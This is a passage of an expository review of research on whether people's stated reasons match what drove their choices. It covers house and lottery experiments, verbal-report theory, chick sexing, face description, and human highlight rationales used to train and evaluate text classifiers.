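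Choosers' advantage over observers need not come from remembering how they decided. A chooser might remember turning down a small flat years ago and infer that she must have cared about size this time too. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they were not. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and other respects should also have shared more of her assumptions about herself, yet they guessed no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues accept that these results do not rule out other kinds of private knowledge. For many practical purposes, it matters little whether the chooser remembers her reasons or infers them, because asking her is still a better way to learn what drove the choice than asking a stranger to work it out.

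### Why older studies found less

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s also compared the weights people reported with weights calculated from their choices or judgements, and mostly found a weaker match. Morris and colleagues argue that these researchers wrongly assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes in full. A renter might note only which home is larger and ignore by how much. A model in which every extra square metre counts will give the wrong weights for her, so researchers who use it will count her as mistaken even if she reports her real weights. Many of the studies also used small groups of undergraduates, who gained or lost nothing by their choices.

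Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, add that the statistics of the time could not easily describe someone who wants a house that is neither too small nor too large. They also object that the older studies often asked for more than 100 judgements, which may have tired people and led them to rely on one attribute. The same objection applies to Morris and colleagues, who asked for 100 choices and found that about half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute. Fewer people might do so if they chose only once and then had to live in the house. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have encouraged simple strategies that are easy to report, but point out that people with more complicated strategies also reported them accurately.

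Cash and Oppenheimer's own experiment used far fewer choices. They asked 239 people to imagine buying a house and to choose 14 times from sets of three homes, which differed in six attributes such as commuting time and mortgage cost. The participants then divided 100 percentage points among the attributes according to how much each had influenced them. They repeated both tasks one or two days later. The stated weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.54 the first time and 0.53 the second.

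These figures are lower than those for homes in the other study, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across the attributes, which shows whether people know that size mattered more to them than traffic. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation for each attribute across people, which shows whether those who say they care a lot about commuting actually care more about it than others do. The second is harder to get right, because knowing that nearly everyone cares about commuting doesn't help. They also assumed that people weighed everything in full, so they may have underestimated some people's self-knowledge, as the older studies did.

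The weights people stated on the first occasion also predicted 82% of their choices on the second, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. Weights fitted to the first set of choices predicted 84%, so asking people was nearly as good as analysing their behaviour. However, the stated weights had some help, because the calculation used the fitted model to determine which levels of each attribute a person liked better. Predicting that most people will prefer a cheaper mortgage also takes no self-knowledge.

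### Explaining lottery choices in writing

Rating a list of attributes is easier than composing a reason. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, asked 86 people in Berlin to explain their choices in their own words. Each person made 20 choices between two lotteries, and the experimenters played one of the chosen lotteries for real money. In one example, the options are a 0.1% chance of €6,000 and a 0.2% chance of €3,000. Both are worth €6 on average, so the choice depends on whether the person cares more about the larger prize or the better chance.

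The computer showed each prize and probability only when participants moved the mouse over it. After every choice, it prompted them to describe how and why they made the decision, including the steps they took to gather information and the reasons they considered. Their answers had a median length of 27 words.

To test the 1,720 explanations, which were short texts in German, Fuławka and colleagues listed 47 possible reasons, based on theories of how people choose between risky options. They wrote each reason both as a sentence and as a formal rule that picks a lottery. One rule, for example, is to find the most likely outcome of each lottery and take the lottery where that outcome is better. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, read each explanation and rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the person had used each reason. The researchers counted a reason as present if the rating was 80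 or more, which gave a median of seven reasons per choice. They then applied the rules for those reasons and took the majority result, which matched the person's choice 95% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model interpreted the explanations correctly and that people rarely wrote in favour of the lottery they had rejected, but much weaker evidence that the reasons produced the choices. Suppose one person takes the €6,000 lottery because she wants the larger prize, and another takes it on a whim and then looks for something to write. Both may say they wanted the larger prize, and both will count as a match. If the second person had picked the other lottery, he could have written that it doubled his chance of winning. Many of the reasons people gave for swapped photographs would pass the same test, because they fitted the face in front of them. The researchers told the model to ignore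 remarks such as "I chose A", but a reason usually reveals which option it supports.

They also ran a harder test, predicting choices without using the explanations people gave for them. They repeatedly took 16 of each person's 20 choices at random and counted how often each reason appeared in the explanations. They then predicted the other four choices by weighting each reason by its count. For comparison, they made a second count that ignored the explanations and included every reason that would have favoured the lottery the person chose.

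The explanations improved the predictions in the second count by up to 3.5 percentage points. They should have added nothing if people had merely picked a reason at random from those that fitted their choice. With the explanations, the predictions relied in effect on about 25 reasons, compared with 40 without them. The improvement is stronger evidence than the 95%, because a reason had to help predict a choice that nobody had written it to justify.

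But the advantage was small, and it depended on how the researchers grouped the explanations. It reached 3.5 points when they predicted a person's choices from that person's own reasons, but those predictions were right only 65% of the time, no better than predictions from everyone's reasons pooled. The researchers were right 76% of the time when they predicted each choice from the reasons other people gave for the same pair of lotteries. Prospect theory, a standard model of how people choose under risk, was right 73% or 75% of the time, depending on how they set its parameters. But when the researchers grouped the explanations by lottery pair, the explanations had no advantage over the count made without them.

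The experiment therefore shows more about which reasons suit which lotteries than about how well individuals know themselves. If most people dislike losing money and also think that is a sensible reason to give, their explanations will help to predict choices even if nobody has remembered a decision correctly. The experiment had no observers, but a further study could show other people the lotteries and the choices and ask them to write the explanations. If their reasons predicted the remaining choices equally well, the advantage would not be evidence of privileged access.

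### When a report can draw on memory

The best-known account of when to trust such reports, *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), is older than either study. It starts from the idea that whatever a person attends to passes through short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. People can report those items while they are still there, and can report some of them later if they have passed into long-term memory. For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report getting 315 along the way, because they had to keep that number in mind, while someone who adds 3 and 4 can report only the answer.

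On this account, a report is most trustworthy when it concerns something the person attended to on a particular occasion, and when they give it during the task or immediately afterwards. People asked how they generally did a long series of tasks may fill gaps in their memory with theories about how one ought to do them. An unprompted mention of a step is also better evidence that someone took it than a "yes" when asked about it, since a person can agree without remembering anything.

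Ericsson and Simon were wary of asking people for reasons, because someone may act without a reason in mind and then have to work one out when asked. They thought this explained many of the errors Nisbett and Wilson had reported. For instance, a reader could not say from memory how a passage about a messy crib changed the impact of a scene, because that would require a comparison with a reading that never took place.

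People can remember which features they looked at and what they thought about them. An interviewer still has to infer what determined the choice, but these memories are better evidence than the person's own theory about it.

Ericsson and Simon cited card-sorting experiments in which people stated a rule before placing each card. In one large set of results, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Because they stated the rule first, they could not have invented it to explain a choice they had already made, but saying it aloud may have committed them to following it.

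Later tests were less favourable to reports that people give after a decision. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, collected such reports on four tasks, including a choice between two gambles, and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who thought aloud while deciding reported more, and revealed more of the steps in their decision, than people who spoke afterwards. But Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud generally slowed people down and changed how accurate they were at simple addition and at choosing between the gambles. Experimenters may therefore have to accept a less complete report if they want to avoid altering the decision.

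Fuławka and colleagues met several of Ericsson and Simon's conditions by asking about each choice straight after it was made and letting people write what they liked. But they also asked "why", which invites people to go beyond what they remember. Morris and colleagues did almost the opposite of what Ericsson and Simon recommended. They waited until people had made 100 choices, asked about all of them together and supplied a list of possible answers. Their participants were still accurate. This may be because, as Ericsson and Simon had suggested, people who follow the same procedure every time simply know what it is. A renter who has looked for the larger home 100 times can say that size mattered without recalling any one of those choices.

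### Attributes on the screen

These experiments made self-knowledge easier in other ways. Participants saw the homes, films and lotteries as lists of words and numbers, so the things that could influence a choice were visible and already had names. They answered questions about their choices soon afterwards, in the same session. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that aren't set out for them in a table. Someone who visits a flat may respond to the light in the hallway or the agent's manner without thinking of either as an attribute of the flat.

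The attributes were also plausible and respectable reasons for a choice, so even Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict accurate reports here. Reports could be less accurate for choices between job applicants, where people may prefer not to know what influenced them.

In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide whether red or blue was the correct answer after seeing the predictions of six sources, each labelled with the chance that it was right. A source with a 50% chance is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect, but such sources still swayed people's choices. In two of the experiments, with 32 people in each, participants also rated how far a given kind of source had influenced each choice. Their ratings tracked the influence that the researchers had calculated, and people could report that the useless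 sources had swayed them, even though they had good reason to deny it.

If they had relied on a general belief about what ought to matter, they would have said the opposite. They may still have inferred the influence, because they had seen which colours the useless sources predicted and knew which colour they had chosen. The influence was also labelled on the screen, and the experimenters asked about it by name.

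Morris and colleagues did the same when they asked people to rate each attribute. This is a proxy question, a narrower substitute for "why did you choose this one?", much like asking someone to rate two AI answers for accuracy and clarity. Rating each attribute reminds people of influences they might otherwise leave out, and lets them express degrees that are awkward to put into a sentence. Few people would write unprompted that size had mattered to them twice as much as quiet. Participants did describe their choices in their own words before they saw the scales, but Morris and colleagues left those descriptions out of their analysis. Their results therefore don't show how much of what people knew about their choices they would have mentioned if asked only "why?"

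## Sexing day-old chicks: skilled judgement that is hard to put into words

A chick sexer has no table of named attributes to work from, unlike the renters and film-goers in those experiments. She picks up a chick a few hours old, squeezes out its droppings, opens its vent with her thumbs and a forefinger, and examines a bump the size of a pinhead for about half a second. Then she drops the chick into a tray for males or females. Professionals sort up to a thousand chicks an hour and get more than 98% of them right, yet many say they have no idea how they tell the sexes apart.

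Egg producers want to remove males early, because males eat expensive feed and never lay. The rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching, and farmers kept poultry for millennia without finding an earlier sign. Japanese researchers found one in the 1920s. In 1934 a Japanese delegation to Canada demonstrated the method to hatcheries from Washington State, and schools for sexers opened in Washington and California the same year.

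### The legend and the record

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use but cannot state. Polanyi's example was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. Chick sexing later became another standard example. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) explains that it appeals to philosophers such as Robert Brandom because it looks like knowledge without justification, since the sexer is reliably right but cannot give reasons. Horsey quotes R. D. Martin, a sexer who wrote a manual on the trade, recalling what a colleague said about one chick: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

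Martin's manual nevertheless contains a rule, according to *Chicken Sexing*, a page from the Australian television programme *Burke's Backyard*. The sexer looks for a rudimentary penis, which all males and 15% of females have. The skill lies in telling those females from males, so the intuition that sexers talk about may matter most for the hard cases.

The best record of what sexers can say comes from *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), which reports interviews with five professionals who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years. They said they looked at the bump, which they called the bead, and most thought the hardest part was interpreting what they saw, such as "reading the bead". Some described male beads as round and female ones as pointy. The sexers could also explain how they handled doubtful chicks. If a tray had produced far more males than females, they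 resisted calling the remaining difficult chicks female, and they sorted the whole tray again if they doubted their work.

They had learned by sexing live chicks while an expert checked the results. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for, and none had seen photographs, even the one who had attended a special school. Horsey, however, describes teachers showing rare or confusing examples and pointing out the telling features, so schools may have varied. The interviews support the part of the legend in which sexers learn mainly from corrections and pick up few words, but not the claim that they cannot say what they are looking at.

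### Asking where instead of why

Irving Biederman first came across the problem of telling male chicks from female in a textbook that reproduced 18 pictures of chicks' genitals, half of them male. He studied the pictures on and off for almost two decades and could not find the difference. Nearly all the other psychologists he asked had failed too. Then a newspaper profiled Heimer Carlson, a Californian who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and Carlson agreed to let Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar watch and question him at work.

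Biederman and Shiffrar asked Carlson to highlight the critical area in each of the 18 pictures by circling it, which he could do easily. His circles showed that the bead lay between or just above the ends of two large lobes. Once they knew where to look, they saw for themselves that the male bead bulges outwards, while the female bead is flat or curves inwards. They sketched the two shapes and showed them to Carlson, who agreed that the shapes distinguished the sexes. People can use this contrast quickly because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas apparent length and degree of curvature change with the viewpoint.

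Biederman and Shiffrar then put the rule on a single sheet that took about a minute to read. The instructions were to find the two lobes, look at the swelling near their ends, and answer "male" if it was round and full like a ball or a watermelon, or "female" if it was flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree.

Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience of chicks took part in a test of the sheet. They first sorted the 18 pictures by intuition, knowing that half were male. The participants at one university then read the sheet and sorted the pictures again in a new order, while those at another university sorted them again without it. The five professionals sorted the same pictures.

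| Group | Correct, all pictures counted equally | Correct, common types counted more |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who did not read the sheet got slightly worse, falling from 59% to 54%.

The instructed novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from a poultry scientist who wanted to illustrate rare and difficult types. In at least one, the printing made an inward curve look like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze and release the bead to see its shape more clearly. None of the novices had learned to open a vent without hurting the bird.

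The design also favoured the sheet somewhat. Biederman and Shiffrar tested the contrast on the same 18 pictures in which they had found it, so it might work less well on new ones. They also divided the novices by university instead of at random. But these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain a gain of more than 20 points after one minute of reading, particularly on a task where experienced psychologists had made no progress in years.

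### Whether experts use the same rule

The sheet helped learners whether or not it described what professionals do. The best evidence that it did describe this is that, after instruction, novices tended to go wrong on the same pictures as professionals, as one would expect if both were judging by the shape of the bead. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from .21 before instruction to .82 after it. Carlson's approval of the sketch is weaker evidence, because he might have approved of any drawing that looked about right.

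Professionals must know more than the rule. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for every chick they sorted correctly and charged them 35 cents for every mistake. At 95% accuracy, which the sexers said they had reached in about two and a half months, a sexer would have lost 80 cents on every hundred chicks. She needed to be right more than 97% of the time to break even. The professionals said they had taken between two and six years, at about a million chicks a year, to reach their best, and several said this was because they had to learn all the "types". One knew of 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than a thousand.

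The usual difference in shape is hard to see in the rare types, so Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that sexers recognise them by their likeness to chicks they have seen before. Saying that a chick looks like an earlier one explains little to someone who never saw the earlier one. But a teacher can show a resemblance even if she can't describe it, and Biederman and Shiffrar proposed an album of the rare types with the critical features marked.

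Horsey tries to explain why experts lose sight of the features they use. Fluent readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. But in Guy Van Orden's experiments, people asked whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They could hardly have made this mistake unless they were turning letters into sounds without noticing. Birdwatchers similarly identify distant birds by an overall look that they call "jizz". Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came close, it proved to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The tail had evidently been contributing to the look, though the birdwatchers may have experienced that look as a single impression.

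According to Horsey, people pick up such cues unconsciously, but only after something has directed their attention to the right place. An instruction can therefore help someone start learning a skill that they later use without thinking of the instruction. This would make the most fluent expert a poor person to ask for the rule. Britain had this problem in 1940, when it urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. Enthusiasts could already do it very well, but they had no idea how they had learned to or how to teach it, and the training centres had to work out their methods partly by trial and error.

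Biederman and Shiffrar got further with Carlson because they did not rely on him to produce the rule. They asked him to point, compared the places he pointed to in males and females, had him check the result, and then tried it on beginners. Pointing and checking are much closer to an expert's daily work than composing a theory. The trial on beginners also guarded against a rule that only sounded right, since a wrong rule would not have improved their scores. Biederman and Shiffrar thought the same approach would suit other visual skills. They gave an example from army training, the rule that a tank whose turret is completely rounded at the back belongs to the Warsaw Pact. This rule is enough to sort all seven tanks they illustrated.

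Asking an expert to point to the evidence works only if it is in one place. Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can judge whether it is abnormal better than chance, even when the image shows no obvious sign of cancer and comes from the opposite breast to the tumour. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, published in 2023, suggests that they are responding to the texture of the whole image, in which case they would have no particular spot to point to. Novices can acquire some of this ability without any explanation. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 people nine training sessions in which they were told only which category each image belonged to, and 12 improved.

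These first impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists judged the same images twice, and only 13 were consistent enough to meet the minimum standard for reliability. A radiologist whose impression changes may have no settled rule to report.

### Jams and university courses

All five professional sexers told Biederman and Shiffrar that they could listen to music while they worked, but four said they could not talk or think about anything else. Explaining a judgement while making it may take up too much attention. Some psychologists make a more worrying claim, that searching for reasons can change the judgement itself.

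In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with those of a panel of trained experts. Some students were told to analyse why they felt as they did about each jam, and the others just tasted them. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was .55 for the students who just tasted the jams and .11 for those who analysed their reasons.

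Wilson and Schooler's explanation goes further than Nisbett and Wilson's. They propose that people who have to find reasons settle on plausible ones and then adjust their opinion to match. Someone who likes a jam but can only think to say that it is lumpy may persuade herself that she doesn't like it.

Researchers gave 243 students information about nine psychology courses and compared their choices with the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. One group wrote down reasons for and against taking each course, another rated how every piece of information affected their interest, and a third just read the information. Both kinds of analysis made students less likely to register for the courses that earlier students recommended. But according to AcaWiki's summary of the research, *Thinking Too Much*, writing reasons did less harm than rating everything and did not significantly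 change how much students said they liked the recommended courses.

Rating everything may have done harm by making the courses look more alike, because every course has something in its favour. The attribute-by-attribute questions that worked well for homes and films could carry the same risk. Morris and colleagues asked for ratings only after people had finished choosing, so the ratings could not affect the choices.

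It is debatable whether the students who analysed their reasons made worse judgements, since people aren't mistaken about which jam they like just because an expert prefers another. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) granted that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed, but assumed that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. The jam experiment also had only about two dozen people in each group, so the true difference could be much smaller than the reported one. Its main lesson for anyone who collects rationales is that the order matters. Having to find reasons before answering may change a labeller's answer, while giving them afterwards can mislead her only on later items.

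### Describing a face

Psychologists have tested the same worry much more thoroughly with faces. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a bank robber from a video were later worse at picking him out of a line-up. They called this effect verbal overshadowing, and in their first experiment the difference was 25 percentage points. Later studies found an average effect of about 12 points, though some found none or the reverse. By 2012 one critic was arguing that researchers had probably published their successes and not their failures.

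Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, settled whether the effect exists. Laboratories in ten countries showed students the original 44-second video. Half of the students then spent five minutes describing the robber, while the others listed countries and their capitals. Later, all of them tried to pick him out of a line-up of eight faces, with the option of saying he was not there.

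By mistake, the organisers had the students write their descriptions straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. In the first experiment of 1990, the delay had come before the description. One laboratory spotted the error, and the organisers arranged a second round in the original order before anyone had analysed the results.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Minimum per group in each laboratory | Drop in correct identifications (95% interval) |
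|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute delay, line-up | 31 | 50 | 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.2) |
| Video, 20-minute delay, description, line-up | 22 | 30 | 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5) |

In the second round, all 22 laboratories found a drop. In the first round, no single laboratory's result was distinguishable from zero, so a count of successes would have looked like a clear failure to replicate. Alogna and colleagues detected the small effect only by combining the results, and it was far below the 22 points that the 1990 research had reported for a similar order.

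The two rounds differed in how long people waited both before and after describing the robber, so they can't show which delay matters. Schooler (2014) noted in *Turning the Lens* that the answer matters for police work. Police have little to worry about if the harm comes from describing a face immediately before trying to recognise it, because they rarely hold a line-up straight after an interview. They have more reason for concern if the harm comes from waiting before giving the description, since few witnesses can describe a criminal at once.

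It is also uncertain whether describing a face damages the memory of it. Schooler pointed out that in the replications, describing the robber made people more likely to say that he was missing from the line-up, but not more likely to pick the wrong man. They may have remembered him as well as people who had not described him, but become more cautious about choosing. To separate these explanations, researchers also need line-ups that do not include the culprit. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, a study from 2022, used both kinds of line-up and different materials. When the culprit was present, both young and older adults identified him less often if they had described him first.

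With other timings, describing a face can help people recognise it later. In *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026) showed 209 students a series of faces in two blocks. After each face disappeared, the students spent 30 seconds describing it, counting backwards or doing sums. They then did a five-minute puzzle before taking a memory test. The analysis left out 31 students who did no better than guessing. On a scale where zero means being unable to tell previously seen faces from new ones, students who had described the faces in one of the blocks scored about 0.74, and those who had described none scored 0.41.

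When students mentioned more features of a face, such as the shape of the nose, they were slightly more confident in their answers but no better at remembering which block they had seen it in. A long, detailed description may therefore make a witness sound surer without making her more accurate.

People can partly put into words even Polanyi's example, recognising faces. In *Let's talk about faces* (2022), pairs of people described photographs to each other to work out whether the photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and their accuracy was only 10% lower than that of people who could see both photographs. Afterwards, the participants did slightly worse at matching faces by eye, though they may just have been tired.

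Specialists who compare faces for the courts put far more into words than chick sexers do. According to *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, their professional guidelines tell them to describe and compare features thoroughly across the whole face, and list the terms to use. Facial examiners consistently outperform the general public, but this doesn't prove that the descriptions help, because training and experience may explain the advantage. Examiners do, however, have both images in front of them, so they can check each word against the face before relying on it.

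## Marking the words that make a film review positive

A person who labels a film review as positive has an advantage over a chick sexer, because her evidence stays on the page and is already in words. But she could explain the label in several ways. She could quote a phrase, such as "a joy from start to finish". She could describe the writer's feelings and say that he obviously had a good time. Or she could state a rule, such as that reviewers who tell people to see a film usually liked it. All of these may be true of the same review, but a program built to use one kind of answer can do little with the others.

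A proxy question for highlights has to tell people what to mark. Tan compared the questions used to collect many published datasets and found that they differed even between datasets with the same task, deciding whether a review is positive or negative.

### One review, two questions

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film or, in a negative review, not to see it. People had to mark enough to be convincing, but were told not to go out of their way to find everything, and they could skim plot summaries. Cansu Sen and colleagues (2020) instead asked people to mark all the words that reflected a review's sentiment.

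The two questions can produce very different highlights. Take this invented review:

> The plot creaks and the first half hour drags. But Ruiz is magnificent, the jokes are sharp, the songs are lovely, and the ending is perfect. Go while it is still in cinemas.

Someone answering the first question might mark "Ruiz is magnificent" and "Go while it is still in cinemas". The last sentence contains no words of praise, but it is the plainest advice to see the film. Someone answering the second might mark "magnificent", "sharp", "lovely" and "perfect". Both people call the review positive and follow their instructions, but of the 13 words they mark between them, only "magnificent" is marked by both.

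Neither person marks "creaks" or "drags", because both questions are only about words that support the label. Tan points out that a review often contains both praise and criticism, and gets its label because one outweighs the other. Anyone who saw only the highlights would not know this reviewer had complaints, so they could not tell how the labeller had weighed them against the praise.

People also differ when they answer the same question. In trials by Zaidan and colleagues, four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 marked passages per review. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80% of the passages that the least thorough one chose, while the least thorough marked at least part of only 40% of the most thorough one's passages. Two of the annotators used some of the same passages to support opposite labels. One passage compared the film *Beloved* to "an incredibly difficult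 chamber drama" paired with a ghost story, which one annotator took as a reason to see the film and the other as a reason to stay away.

Tan found similar differences in the instructions for fact-checking datasets. Labellers for one dataset had to check whether the sentences they had chosen would, on their own, give them strong reason to believe or reject a claim. Labellers for another had to remove any sentence that the rest could do without. Only the second instruction requires labellers to remove a sentence that repeats another's point. Tan could not say how much such wording affects the highlights, because nobody had studied it.

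### Nothing to mark

Some labels depend on what a text does not contain. In one dataset that Tan describes, 40 undergraduates marked the personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. If a comment contained no attack, the correct response was to mark nothing. A student who read every word and found them all harmless had no particular word to mark as her reason, so her response would look the same as that of a student who had not read the comment.

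A different instruction can separate these cases. Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues (2020) asked people whether web pages were relevant to a search. Anyone who judged a page irrelevant had to paste in text showing that it was about something else, or type a sentence saying that the text had not helped them decide. A similar option for harmless comments would at least record that the labeller had looked for an attack.

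### Testing highlights by deletion

A highlight can look sensible and still leave out something important. To check, researchers usually compare a trained model's prediction on the full text with its predictions on the marked words alone and on the text without them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gave three conditions for a good rationale. The marked words should be enough to predict the label, the remaining words should not be enough, and the marked words should be few and mostly next to one another. Without the last condition, marking the whole review would meet the other two.

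Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, used the first two conditions to score human highlights from 0 to 1. In their formulas, p is the probability that the model gives to the label it chose after reading the full text:

Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the marked words))

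Higher is better for both. Suppose a model reads the invented review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. With made-up but reasonable figures for the shortened texts, the two highlights would score as follows:

| Highlight | p, marked words only | Sufficiency | p, marked words removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important reasons to see the film | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
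| All words reflecting the sentiment | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The first highlight is nearly enough by itself for the model to judge the review positive, but removing it changes the prediction little because "sharp", "lovely" and "perfect" are still there. The labeller made no mistake, since she wasn't asked to mark every positive word. The model is more confident when given only the second highlight than when given the full review, because the highlight leaves out the complaints.

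### How human highlights scored

Carton and colleagues scored the highlights in six datasets, including Zaidan's film reviews and the Wikipedia comments, and found that the highlights often scored poorly. The most accurate of the four kinds of model they tried was RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. With RoBERTa, the average comprehensiveness for each dataset was only about 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the highlights were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler models, perhaps because RoBERTa made more use of the surrounding text.

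Some of the low scores were the labellers' fault. One labeller, checking the claim that *No Way Out* was released in 1997, didn't highlight the album's title, and the highlight had a sufficiency of 0.005. Another marked only one of two insults in a Wikipedia comment. The comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the model could still recognise an attack from the other insult.

In other cases the model was at fault. One pair of sentences described a man who "sits" on a couch and a man who is "laying down" on it. The labeller marked "sits" and "laying", which is where the sentences conflict, but the model had not learned that these words conflict. The sufficiency was 0.002.

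A high score can be just as misleading. One polite Wikipedia comment had nothing marked, and its blank highlight had a sufficiency of 0.971. The model predicted "no attack" even when it had no text to read, so taking away the whole comment hardly changed its answer. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each highlight with a blank one:

Adjusted sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of a blank) / (1 − sufficiency of a blank)

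If a model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.98 after reading a comment and 0.95 after reading nothing, a blank highlight has a sufficiency of 0.97 but an adjusted sufficiency of 0. After this adjustment, the highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than blanks.

Deleting words also produces text that nobody would write. A model trained on whole reviews may do badly on "magnificent sharp lovely perfect" only because it has never seen anything like it. Researchers can train the model on marked words before testing it, but it may then learn to use the pattern of marks instead of the meaning of the words. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, labellers followed different marking rules for different labels, so the pattern could reveal the answer. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that a model trained this way was right almost every time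 from the marked words alone, and they thought this leak was probably the reason. They suggested that the real value of a set of marked words lies somewhere between its scores with and without this training.

The model's confidence may also matter less than its accuracy. In the 2020 study, highlights for a reading-comprehension dataset had a sufficiency of 0.85, which means that the model became less confident in its original answers when given only the marked sentences. Its accuracy nevertheless rose. On four of the six datasets, including the film reviews, a model given only the highlights, with or without training on them, was more accurate than one given the full text. People had often marked the text the model needed and left out text that led it to wrong answers.

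However, these tests measure how the marked words affect a model, and don't show that the same words influenced the person who marked them. A labeller might decide that a review is positive because of its last sentence, then mark "perfect" because it looks like a reason. Her highlight could score well on both measures without faithfully explaining her decision. In Zaidan's main dataset, one of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews to support labels that were already known, so he was not explaining how anyone had decided.

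### Training on highlights

Highlights can be good teaching material even if they are not faithful. A model given only a label has to learn which of the several hundred words in a review were responsible for it, and a highlight narrows the search.

Zaidan and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a simple model that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. For every highlight, they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted, and told the program that it should be less sure about the copy. For a positive review, the rule was:

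score(full review) − score(copy without the passage) ≥ µ

Here µ is the smallest acceptable difference in the score. If deleting "Ruiz is magnificent" changed the score by less than µ, the program had to give those words more weight or incur a penalty.

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%. But highlighting roughly doubled the time three of the four annotators needed, and more than quadrupled it for the other. A fairer comparison is therefore between 1,600 reviews with labels only and 800 with labels and highlights, which most of the annotators could have finished in about the same time. The accuracies were 88.5% and 89.3%, a difference of less than two reviews in a test set of 200. On these figures, adding highlights was about as useful as spending the same time labeling more reviews.

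*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that highlights made by a program helped the model just as much as human highlights did. This suggests that much of the gain came from pointing the model to words likely to matter, and that knowing what had persuaded a particular reader added little.

Later language models have less to gain from this kind of help, since they have usually learned that "magnificent" is praise before they see a single labelled review. Carton, Kanoria and Tan tried several ways of teaching highlights to one such model, BERT. In the standard method, one part of the system learns to pick out the words that a person would mark, and another part predicts the label from those words alone. This made the model less accurate on two of three datasets:

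| Task | Labels only | Standard method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Fact-checking | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The best methods let the model see the whole text, with the important words tagged. On two of the datasets, they also penalised the model more for missing a word that people had marked than for picking an extra one. All the gains in the table are too large to be chance except the last, but the researchers picked each best method from dozens of variants, which may exaggerate the gains.

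The researchers had chosen the heavier penalty after deliberately damaging some human highlights. In the reading-comprehension task, BERT was right 74% of the time when given only the marked sentences and 68% of the time when given the full text. This advantage disappeared when the researchers deleted about 40% of the marked words at random. Adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less.

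About a quarter of the highlights in that task led the model to the wrong answer. The model would have got 27% of those cases right with the full text. Ignoring such highlights during training did not improve accuracy on any of the three datasets and clearly reduced it on two. The researchers thought the model might have had too few examples left to learn from.

### Choosing highlights by their scores

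If sufficiency measured how much a model can learn from a highlight, researchers could use it to choose which highlights to train on. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested whether it does, using four small language models and 14 tasks from six datasets. The tasks included judging extracts from film reviews, detecting hate speech and recognising arguments. The researchers trained each model three times with highlights and three times without. The training with highlights penalised a model when its attention, the weight it gives each word, differed from what people had marked.

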